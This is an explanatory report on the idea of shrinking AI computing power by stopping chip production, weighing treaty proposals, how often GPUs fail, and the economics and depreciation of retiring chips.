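# Shrinking AI computing power by stopping chip production and letting existing chips wear out

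## The proposal and the stock it would act on

Modern AI systems need enormous amounts of computation, almost all of which runs on a few families of specialised processors called AI chips. A government that wanted to slow or halt the development of more powerful systems could therefore restrict how owners use these chips, or have the chips destroyed. It could also stop or cap the manufacture of new AI chips and wait while the existing ones fail or go out of service. The country's computing power would then shrink without anyone destroying working chips.

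No agreement exists to stop making AI chips and let the existing ones wear out. The idea appears in the notes to a draft treaty and as a minor part of more drastic proposals. Judging it requires knowing what stock of chips it would affect and how fast that stock is growing.

### Chips, factories and a common unit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One such chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware and models.

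Most designers spend a year or longer on a chip design, then send the files to another company's fabrication plant, or fab. There, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains, engineers build the circuits on wafers, thin discs of extremely pure silicon usually 300 mm across. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, runs the fabs that produce nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is the most expensive part of the package. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. Huawei, which US export controls have cut off from TSMC, uses a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

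An agreement to stop chip production would need to apply in only a few places, although confirming that the factories have stopped is a separate problem.

Chips differ so much in speed that their number is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates this multiple by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100s. In the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's *AI chip production* page, Nvidia's older A100 is rated at about 0.32, and the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, at 0.15.

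H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running a finished model. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. Under a treaty that capped H100-equivalents, a party could swap in chips with better memory and connections, stay at its limit, and still run more AI than before.

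### How large the stock is, and how young

The stock is all the working AI chips that a country or company holds at a given moment. Production is the yearly flow that adds to it. A production stop ends this flow at once, but the stock shrinks only as fast as existing chips stop working.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 amounted to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips was about the same, because the average chip happened to be about as fast as an H100. Some of those chips were still waiting to be installed. If chips enter use one quarter after delivery, the working stock was closer to 16 million H100-equivalents, and if they take two quarters, it was closer to 12 million.

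The total had grown to around 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, if sales to the middle of 2025 came to about 12 million and the total then rose 2.6-fold in a year. That is a rough inference, but it fits the trend in new sales. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when the H100 arrived and ChatGPT had set off a rush for hardware, the rate was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, appears in the sales figures. But TPU shipments from Google's supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according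 to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for these totals span about a factor of two, and the database leaves out smaller designers. It also doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. That omission hardly matters while the stock multiplies every year, because old chips are a small part of the total. Under a freeze, only retirements would change the total.

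Growth this fast means that most of the computing power is in recently sold chips. If cumulative sales multiply by a factor g each year, the share of computing power less than n years old is 1 − 1/gⁿ. With g at 2.6, 62% of the total is under a year old, 85% is under two years old and 94% is under three. The average age is about one year. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures support this. They add up to only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, so more than 90% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old. The early records are incomplete, but the missing chips were too few and too slow to change this conclusion.

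A freeze would therefore begin with a stock that is nearly new and very concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

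### Three versions of the rule

The stock of chips at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, minus those lost to failure or retirement, plus new production. An agreement of this kind can set new production in three ways.

- A **production freeze** sets it to zero. Nobody makes new AI chips, and the stock falls by whatever attrition takes.
- A **replacement cap** allows enough new chips to make up for some or all of the losses. With full replacement the stock holds steady. If parties may replace half of what they lose, it falls at half the speed of a freeze.
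- A **tightening cap** starts as a replacement cap and shrinks each year, for example from full replacement in the first year to none in the fifth. After that it is a freeze.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a tenth of the stock drops out of use each year. After five years, a freeze would leave 59% of the original computing power, the tightening cap in the example would leave 77%, and full replacement would leave all of it.

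Even the mildest version, which would let owners replace every lost chip, would be a severe shock to the industry because it would cut production by more than four fifths. The world added about 19 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026, almost all of them expanding the stock rather than replacing lost chips. Replacing a tenth of a stock of 31 million would take only about 3 million. The versions differ more in their later effects. A replacement cap keeps some production lines running and their engineers in practice, which preserves the computing services people rely on but would also help a party that later decided to break the agreement.

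Unlike a freeze, a replacement cap could also let total computing power grow if it counts chips. An owner who loses a tenth of its H100s and replaces each with a TPUv7 ends the year with 13% more computing power. Epoch AI reports that the performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, so the gain from each replacement would grow as long as designs kept improving. To prevent this, the cap has to count H100-equivalents, or the agreement has to stop chip designs from advancing. Someone also has to verify that each replaced chip is really gone.

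### The draft agreement and its fallback

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text to consider limiting chip production. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and proposes a treaty to delay the development of superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each party would have to gather every chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, where inspectors could check what the owners do with the chips.

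Article VI deals with production, mainly through surveillance. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fab to a declared data centre. Paragraph 7 also lets the treaty's Executive Council, at first the US and China, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limits should permit "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications" while preventing parties from stockpiling. This is looser than a replacement cap because the council need not impose limits, and the stock could still grow a little if it did. The paragraph contains no measure intended to shrink the stock.

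Other articles would still supply much of what a real replacement cap needs. Article V treats a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction, so an owner could not claim a replacement for a chip still in storage. Article VIII restricts research into faster chips and better ways of making them, which would keep each replacement close in performance to the chip it replaced.

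Scher and colleagues mention a complete ban on producing new AI chips only in the notes, as a fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Paragraph 2 contains a narrower ban, under which any factory that inspectors cannot properly track must halt AI chip production until they can track it.

Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production to a ban for several reasons. The most obvious is that a ban would give up new chips that would be valuable for running existing AI services and for uses that do not push towards superintelligence. They add that a ban would still require inspectors to confirm that factories have closed or now make only other kinds of chip. They also think monitoring is practicable because the supply chain is so narrow. The right to make and own chips under supervision also gives countries a reason to join the treaty, which a ban would remove.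 They grant that under a ban, fewer chips would be at risk of diversion to secret projects.

The argument about cost seems hard to dispute. But the case for feasibility depends on inspectors being able to tell permitted uses of a chip from forbidden ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to become harder as AI improves. They wrote that AI systems as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed the creation of superintelligence merely by running. AI systems have advanced a great deal since then and now do a growing share of AI research. If running a model can itself be dangerous, watching for large training runs is no longer enough, and the fallback seems more likely to be needed.

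### Breakout time

The other consideration is what happens if a party cheats or walks out. Breakout time is the interval between a party's decision to break an agreement and its completion of the AI system that the agreement forbids. A longer breakout time gives other countries more time to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They estimate that if the world decommissioned both its chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it lacked. But because they expect monitoring to work, they do not think the longer warning clearly justifies shutting off all AI chips.

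A production freeze falls between these two positions. On its first day, every chip is still there and breakout time is as short as before. Breakout time lengthens only as the stock wears out, and how much it can lengthen depends on whether the factories have closed permanently or could return to making AI chips after a few years of making phone parts.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years for a run of that size. At the same rate per chip, 20,000 H100-equivalents, a thousandth of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, would need about 14 hours. The real time would be somewhat longer because large clusters lose efficiency, but no believable amount of wear would put such runs out of a major power's reach. Attrition could only make a difference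 to systems that need vastly more computation, and nobody knows how much a superintelligence would need. To prevent runs near the threshold, a freeze would have to be combined with inspection of how owners use their remaining chips.

### Destroying chips instead

A faster option is to destroy chips rather than wait for them to wear out. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the United States and China could each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some agreed level of capability. Greenblatt's reason is that it is easy to verify that a chip has been destroyed, but difficult to be sure that a running chip is not advancing AI capabilities. Greenblatt concedes that a well-executed comprehensive deal would be better, since it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business.

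The scheme needs each side to know roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to estimate this to within 5% either way, which would be enough for a modest cut. One critic called this optimistic, citing estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg that differ by 50%, and added that errors matter more as cuts get deeper. If a country has 100 chips, the other side has counted 95, and 90% of the counted chips are destroyed, the country keeps nine or ten of those plus the five uncounted ones, nearly 50% more than the deal intended. With attrition, the same error builds up more slowly, as uncounted chips become a growing share of those left.

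Another objection is that shrinking computing power would be wasteful. Even an old GPU can do useful civilian work, whereas a surplus warhead does nothing for the economy, which weakens supporters' comparison with the nuclear arms reduction treaties. A production freeze reduces this waste by letting owners use their existing chips until they fail. This advantage is limited, though, because at the current rate of growth a freeze would prevent more computing power from being built in its first year than all existing chips provide.

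The AI researcher David Krueger went further in 2026, calling for governments to dismantle AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger argues that this would spare the world a choice between mass surveillance and the unchecked spread of dangerous AI. Progress in AI depends on vast spending on hardware from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries, and those governments could close the companies. They could compensate the firms and pay above the market price for any unrecorded chip that someone handed in. Krueger thinks the main loss to consumers would be AI itself, because phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. Krueger also warns that delay would weaken the plan, as chips accumulate and knowledge of how to make them spreads. The plan is vague about which chips and factories it covers. One reader asked whether TSMC would have to close altogether,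 since Krueger seems to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. The answer would greatly affect the plan's cost and how quickly someone could reverse it.

Krueger's plan covers the factories as well as the chips. This matters because destroying chips would gain very little time if production continued. If the world had destroyed half of its AI computing power in mid-2026 and kept producing chips at the present trend, new chips would have made up the loss in about five months. Making up a 90% loss would have taken around eight months. If production stopped and no chips were destroyed, new chips would not replace those that wore out, but the pace of decline would depend on how long the existing chips last. Most are under two years old, so their owners have little evidence of this yet.

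## How often AI chips physically fail

If chip production stopped, the stock of AI chips would shrink at least as fast as chips broke beyond repair. The failure rate is the share of working chips that permanently fail in a year. Cloud companies rarely publish it, so estimates rely on logs from large training runs, the long record of one supercomputer, and scattered reports about old chips still in service. These estimates range from under 2% to 30% or more a year, and much of the disagreement comes from people counting different things.

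### Why the rate changes with age

An AI chip's processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit in one package, which is soldered to a board that also carries resistors, power regulators and connectors. Owners can't swap a bad memory stack as they would a memory module in a desktop computer, so they may lose the whole unit to a fault in one small part.

Some units leave the factory with a weak joint or a flawed component and fail within weeks or months. Heat cycling damages others. As a chip warms up under load and cools afterwards, its materials expand and contract by different amounts, and the strain slowly cracks the solder. Chips also wear gradually whenever they are running, because current pushes metal atoms out of place in the wiring and voltage breaks down the thin insulating layers inside the transistors.

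Failure rates tend to be high at first, as defective units fail, then low for some years, then higher as the chips wear out. Engineers call this the bathtub curve. They often model each phase with a Weibull distribution, in which the risk of failure at age t is proportional to t^(k−1). The risk falls with age if k is below 1, rises if k is above 1, and stays constant if k equals 1, which is what people assume when they quote a single yearly rate.

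Hardware can fail more often when a cluster is new. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives an initial hardware failure rate of 2% a day for a new cluster of thousands of GPUs. The operators cut this to 0.1% by addressing recurring problems such as memory errors. They also found that machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and kept them out of large training runs. But 0.1% a day is still more than 36% a year. If those failures were permanent, most of the cluster would be gone within three years, so most of them must have been repairable.

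### Faults that stop a job

Training a large model uses thousands of chips for one calculation, and a fault in one chip usually halts them all. Operators log these interruptions carefully because they are expensive, and most published failure rates for AI chips actually measure how often the interruptions happen.

*Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting interrupted training jobs, distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a "hardware-operable" failure, a process crashes or hangs, but the job can resume on the same GPUs. In a "fatal" failure, somebody must reset, repair or replace the hardware before using it again, though a reset alone may be enough. According to figures the paper cites, a restart on the same hardware was enough for 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

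The distinction matters more for newer chips. *Leto* cites production data showing that H100s with 96 GB of memory have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s with 40 GB. The larger memory may explain most of that gap. Newer GPUs are also better at containing such errors, so that one process crashes and the chip keeps working.

A machine removed from service doesn't necessarily have a dead chip. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that operators exclude machines for confirmed hardware failures, but also for poor performance or as a precaution. It draws on Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, which covers two clusters with roughly 24,000 A100s in total. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. Multiplying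 by twelve gives 24–60% a year, but this overstates permanent losses because repaired hardware returns to service.

*From Detection to Recovery* also cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is 17 or 18 failures a year for every 100 GPUs, counting failures of every kind.

### The 9% figure

The most quoted failure rate for modern AI chips, 9% a year, comes from a calculation of this kind. In 2024 Meta described how it had trained its model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs, including their links to one another, and 72 to high-bandwidth memory. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the website Tom's Hardware, scaled these numbers up to a year:

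(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

Shilov then tripled the result to get 27% over three years. The arithmetic is right, but it treats all 220 faults as dead chips. If restarts alone fixed 22.7% of them, as at ByteDance, the rate falls to 7%. If restarts fixed 73%, it falls to 2.5%. Resets and repairs would lower both numbers further. (These shares cover failures of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to GPU faults.)

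Later data support the lower readings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs that use the same generation of memory as the H100. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. High-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, with 155 interruptions (22.9%). Faulty GPU computation, formerly the top cause, had dropped to fourth, with 50 (7.4%). If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual, the interruptions from these two causes equal about 3% of the GPUs a year.

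| Faults per 100 GPUs a year | Llama 3 run | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 6.1 | 0.8 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Total | 9.1 | 3.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in GPU faults, though the two sources may define their categories slightly differently. The engineers credit work on specific failure modes and "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". The work on failure modes suggests that many earlier faults were avoidable and not a sign of chips wearing out. But GPUs that operators have already taken out of service can't cause interruptions, so a low interruption rate can hide some permanent losses.

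None of these logs covers a chip's later years. For that, the evidence has to come from older hardware.

### The Titan record

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran from late 2012 until August 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs in 200 cabinets. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air came in at the bottom.

Its first problem appeared before full production began. Oak Ridge Today reported that the connectors joining the processors to the GPUs had too much gold on their pins. The gold reacted with the solder, which became unstable and cracked.

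*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that the laboratory then saw one failure a week, or about 0.3% of the GPUs a year, although it had expected one a day. Failures rose from July 2015 through 2016. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, enough to lose 23% of the machine in a year at that rate.

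*Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* traces most of the failures to a resistor on the GPU's board, not to the GPU chip itself. The resistor was not of the sulphur-resistant type, and silver sulphide built up on it until the circuit broke. The only fix was a new GPU module. By then Nvidia had stopped making the K20X and had not planned for so many spares. Oak Ridge still replaced 9,500 GPUs by July 2017, some with existing units it tracked down and others with newly manufactured ones. Under a production freeze, only existing units would be available.

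*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 lost their connection to the host processor and 3,093 suffered memory errors that the hardware could detect but not correct. The other 15,099, or 78%, had not failed by the time their records ended. Disconnections and one of two groups of memory errors clustered around a GPU age of 3.5 years. For disconnections, the fitted Weibull distribution has a shape parameter (k) of about 5, so a GPU's risk at four years was about 16 times its risk at two, and a constant yearly rate would have been badly wrong for this machine.

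*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020), the original study of the Titan data, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years of service. Dividing the 4,220 failures by that total gives an average failure rate of about 4% a year, which is still useful for comparison.

This could be too low, because Oak Ridge deliberately removed the GPUs most likely to fail, and some of the 15,099 would have died if left in place. Min and colleagues also note that the published data leave out other kinds of failure. If all 9,500 replaced GPUs counted as losses, the rate up to mid-2017 would be about 11% a year. On the other hand, most of the failures came from one badly chosen resistor. Only a few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed before Titan shut down. But even the oldest GPUs in that group had run for only about three and a half years, which is around the age when many of the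 earlier failures happened.

### How Titan became a 30% yearly loss

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws a far higher rate from the same machine. Its appendix states that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. It takes the reciprocal of that number as the failure rate and sets the yearly loss of computing power at 0.3. (The exact reciprocal is 0.36.)

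In Titan's older batch of GPUs, 78% never failed while under observation. If Titan had lost 30% of its GPUs each year, only 34% would have been left after three years and 12% after six. Many GPUs in the older batch were removed early, so not all were observed for six years, but early removals can't explain a gap this large.

The mistake is to calculate a failure rate from the average age at failure when most units have not failed. Suppose 100 chips run for six years and two of them die, one aged two and the other aged four. The average age at failure is three years, and its reciprocal is 33% a year. But the 100 chips ran for a total of 594 years with two failures, so the actual rate is 0.3% a year. Dividing failures by total running time in the same way gives the 4% above for Titan.

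A yearly loss of 30% might still be a fair allowance for chips that lose their commercial value as better ones appear, but it isn't a physical failure rate. A forecast that used it as one would greatly overstate how quickly a production freeze would shrink computing power.

### Old chips still in service

An even shorter estimate has circulated widely since 2024. Shilov reported a remark, attributed to an unnamed AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that a data-centre GPU in use 60–70% of the time would last one to two years, or three at most. Shilov could not verify the speaker's identity, but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more of heat.

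Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the remark to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor. It looked like part of a transcript from Tegus, a service that pays industry insiders to answer analysts' questions. Goedecke accepts that the speaker was probably a real architect at Google, but notes that insiders have an incentive to sound confident in such interviews. The speaker also didn't give an actual failure rate, which someone who knew it could have done.

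Several reports contradict the claim. Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip that Nvidia started making in 2020. Summit, Titan's successor at Oak Ridge, ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. A commenter on an internet forum described a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4% a year.

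These reports show that chips can last well beyond three years, but they are weaker evidence of how many do. Google's old TPUs are the ones that lasted, and nobody outside the company knows how many others failed. Amazon can keep a server running by replacing its failed GPUs, and Goedecke raises the possibility that it has a backlog of unused A100s for this. Still, if three years were the limit, nearly every A100 from the first two years of production would have failed by the end of 2024, and a cloud company would have had trouble finding enough spares to hide the failures.

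The Titan supercomputer was also retired before it wore out. Its operator, OLCF, shut it down to make room for a much larger supercomputer called Frontier, according to OLCF's *Farewell Titan* (2019).

### Running chips cooler, or not at all

Owners have some control over how quickly their chips age. On Titan, heat was the main difference between the GPUs that failed and those that lasted. Nvidia built a model to predict which GPUs would fail next, based on their age, location and exposure to heat. It was more than 90% accurate when failures were at their peak. In *SSH-Net*, Min, Wang and Chen (2026) reanalysed the data with a neural network and again found the highest risk in the top cage, where the air was warmest.

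Goedecke reads the survival curves for the bottom cage as showing more than 95% of GPUs still working after three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the cage's coolest positions, compared with a little over 60% in its warmest. The coolest positions therefore lost under 2% of their GPUs a year, and the warmest about 8%. Part of the difference may be specific to the faulty resistor, since heat speeds up corrosion.

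For many kinds of wear, engineers estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of damage is proportional to e^(−E/kT). T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (not the Weibull k) and E is the energy needed to start the process. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon, a part running at 60°C ages about a quarter as fast as one at 80°C. The equation doesn't cover solder cracking, which depends on how often and how far the temperature swings, so a steady moderate load damages a chip less than bursts of heavy work.

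An owner can lower a chip's temperature by improving the cooling or giving the chip less work. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, treat both as influences on Titan's GPUs: job scheduling determined how much heat the GPUs produced, and a cabinet's place in the room affected how well that heat escaped. Slowing the clock also helps, because a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. The power a chip uses for switching rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage, so running the chip a fifth slower and at a fifth less voltage roughly halves that power.

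Cloud companies have little reason today to extend a GPU's life by using it less. Shilov notes that these companies want to earn back a GPU's price quickly, and a lightly used one takes longer to pay for itself. An owner who could not buy another chip would have more reason to use its existing ones lightly.

Wang and colleagues note that Titan's resistors could fail in GPUs that were doing no work, as long as current was flowing. A chip with no power has no current in its wiring, no voltage across its insulation and no heat cycles, so most forms of wear should nearly stop. Corrosion can continue, because sulphur in the air attacks silver even when the power is off. But in clean, dry storage, a chip could plausibly remain almost new for years. A party that stored some of its chips unpowered would lose far fewer of them than one that ran them all.

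### A low, middle and high rate

The evidence supports a range of about 2% to 10% a year for chips in regular use.

| Failure rate | Basis |
|---|---|
| Low: 2% a year | Titan's GPUs in the coolest positions lost under 2% a year over six years. The lower correction to the Llama 3 count gives 2.5%, before allowing for repairs. |
| Middle: 4% a year | Titan's recorded failures divided by its total years of service. The 32,000-GPU job gives about 3% if every GPU and memory fault is a dead chip. |
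| High: 10% a year | The Llama 3 run gives 9% if every fault is a dead chip. Titan gives 11% if every replaced GPU is a loss. |

The middle rate is the best single guess, but it relies heavily on data from a machine with an unusual defect and GPUs much less demanding than modern ones. A K20X drew about 235 watts, a third of what an H100 draws, and had no stacked memory. Modern cooling is better, and the newer logs show similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring. The low rate suits an owner who runs chips gently and repairs what can be repaired. The high rate allows for hard use, poor cooling or a shortage of spare parts.

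All three treat the risk as constant, which is least likely to hold in the later years of a freeze. H100s went into wide use in 2023 and Blackwell chips in 2025, so there is little data on either beyond the age at which Titan's problems began. After Oak Ridge had replaced about half of Titan's GPUs, Zimmer and colleagues put the failure rate of the remaining 9,188 old ones at five a day, or 20% a year. If today's chips have a similar hidden flaw, a stock that had been shrinking by a few per cent a year could start shrinking by 20%. The flaw might also affect only one model of chip, and so reduce one country's stock much more than another's.

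## Why owners retire chips, and how a freeze would change that

Owners often retire working chips because they can replace them with better ones, as Oak Ridge did with Titan's chips. Companies usually put the useful life of an AI chip at five or six years, but that figure comes from a market in which a much faster chip goes on sale every year or so. A production freeze would stop those new chips from being made, so owners would have far less reason to retire a working one.

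### When it pays to replace a working chip

A data centre has a limited supply of electricity, cooling and floor space, and every chip uses some of it. An old chip can therefore be worth removing even while it makes money, if a new one would make more from the same slot. The owner gains by replacing it when

R_new − C_new − K > R_old − C_old

R is the slot's yearly revenue, C is the yearly cost of running the chips in it, and K is the price of the new chips divided by the years the owner expects to use them. What the owner paid for the old chips doesn't appear, because that money is already spent. (Any resale value of the old chips would add a little to the left side.)

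Suppose a slot has 150 kilowatts of power. A 50-megawatt site holds about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). That is about 2 kilowatts per GPU, so the slot can hold a rack of 72. If an H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the same slot can hold 100 of them. In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the price of a 72-GPU rack at about $3 million and its running cost at about $0.2 million a year. The example assumes that the H100s cost the same to run as the new rack, that customers rent every chip around the clock, and that the new rack lasts five years.

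| Per year | Keep 100 H100s | Refill with 72 Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $2.87 million | $4.26 million |
| Running cost | $0.20 million | $0.20 million |
| Share of the new rack's price | none | $0.60 million |
| Left over | $2.67 million | $3.46 million |

The owner gains about $0.8 million a year by removing 100 working, profitable chips. The gain would be smaller if the building needed new cooling, and it would disappear if H100 rents rose above about $4.18 an hour while Blackwell rents stayed the same.

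Under a production freeze, the owner can't buy the new rack. Retiring the H100s would leave an empty slot that earns nothing, so the owner is better off keeping them as long as their revenue exceeds their running cost. In this example, that holds until the rent falls below 23 cents an hour, a drop of 93%.

### The dispute over depreciation

Most published figures for a chip's useful life come from company accounts. Companies spread a chip's price over the years they expect to use it, recording a yearly expense called depreciation. For a $30,000 chip, that expense is $6,000 a year over five years or $5,000 a year over six, so assuming a longer life raises reported profit.

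The large technology companies lengthened their depreciation schedules several times in the early 2020s. Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and expected to save $3.7 billion in 2023, according to The Stack. Amazon moved to six years in early 2024. In early 2025, Amazon cut some of its equipment back to five years, citing faster progress in AI, while Meta extended most of its servers to five and a half (Cooper, *Hyperscaler depreciation*, 2026). Meta's change was worth $2.9 billion in 2025, or almost 4% of its expected pre-tax profit (The Star, *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year*, 2025).

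| Company | Assumed life of servers, mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some equipment, up to 6 for the rest |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers |
| Microsoft | 6 years |
| Alphabet | 6 years |

The figures for Microsoft and Alphabet come from 李's June 2026 article *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, which also gives six years for Meta. In July, Microsoft extended its data centre lifespans to soften the cost of its AI spending, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026).

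Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, argued in late 2025 that these schedules were much too long. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice a common fraud. Cooper is not persuaded. Accounting rules define useful life as the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can honestly give the same server different lives. A company that overestimates useful life also has to correct the estimate later, as Amazon did when it took a charge of about $920 million for equipment it had decided to retire early.

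In *Lifespan of AI Chips* (2025), Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, puts the real lifespan of AI chips at one to three years, for two reasons. The first is physical wear, but the evidence for it is the anonymous remark attributed to a Google architect, and later reports about old chips contradict that remark. The second is obsolescence. Nvidia's GB200 runs trained models four to five times faster than an H100, so a company that keeps its H100s may be unable to match a competitor's prices.

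Nvidia responds to such criticism by saying that old chips move to lighter work. A company might train its largest models on a new chip, use it a few years later to run finished models, and then sell it for general scientific computing. In another piece, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Kshirsagar doubts that enough buyers exist for this. Most businesses rent computing power rather than own it, and the firms equipped to house used chips are largely the ones that want to sell them. Kshirsagar also cites rental prices. In December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from more than $8 at the peak, and an A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar thinks these prices covered running costs and a small margin, and that power limits would soon make old chips uneconomic at any price.

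That seems to overestimate running costs. The estimate from Carpinelli and colleagues works out at about 32 cents an hour for a Blackwell GPU, which uses more electricity than an A100. Even if an A100 cost twice that to run, its owner would still have a reason to keep it running at a rent of $1.35 an hour.

Chris Brightman, head of the investment firm Research Affiliates, also estimates that a chip becomes obsolete after about three years. By his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 made $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. But he counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, purchase price and cost of capital combined. If the $4,400 loss includes $6,000 of depreciation, the chip still brings in $1,600 more than it costs to run, so an owner with nothing better to install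 would keep it.

The H100s that entered service in 2023 reached their fourth year in 2026, so owners can now compare Brightman's figures with actual rents. SemiAnalysis reported a rent of $2.35 an hour for one-year contracts in March 2026. At that rate, a fully rented H100 brings in about $20,600 a year, which comfortably covers its running cost and a $6,000 depreciation charge.

Others have given reasons to expect longer lives. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) summarises a note by analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who point out that better software has made the A100 two to three times faster than at launch. They also think that a company running finished models can often make up for slower chips by using more of them. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's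 *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. It also rebooked a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when their first contract ended. CoreWeave and Nvidia both profit when investors believe that chips last, but CoreWeave's signed contracts are better evidence than a forecast.

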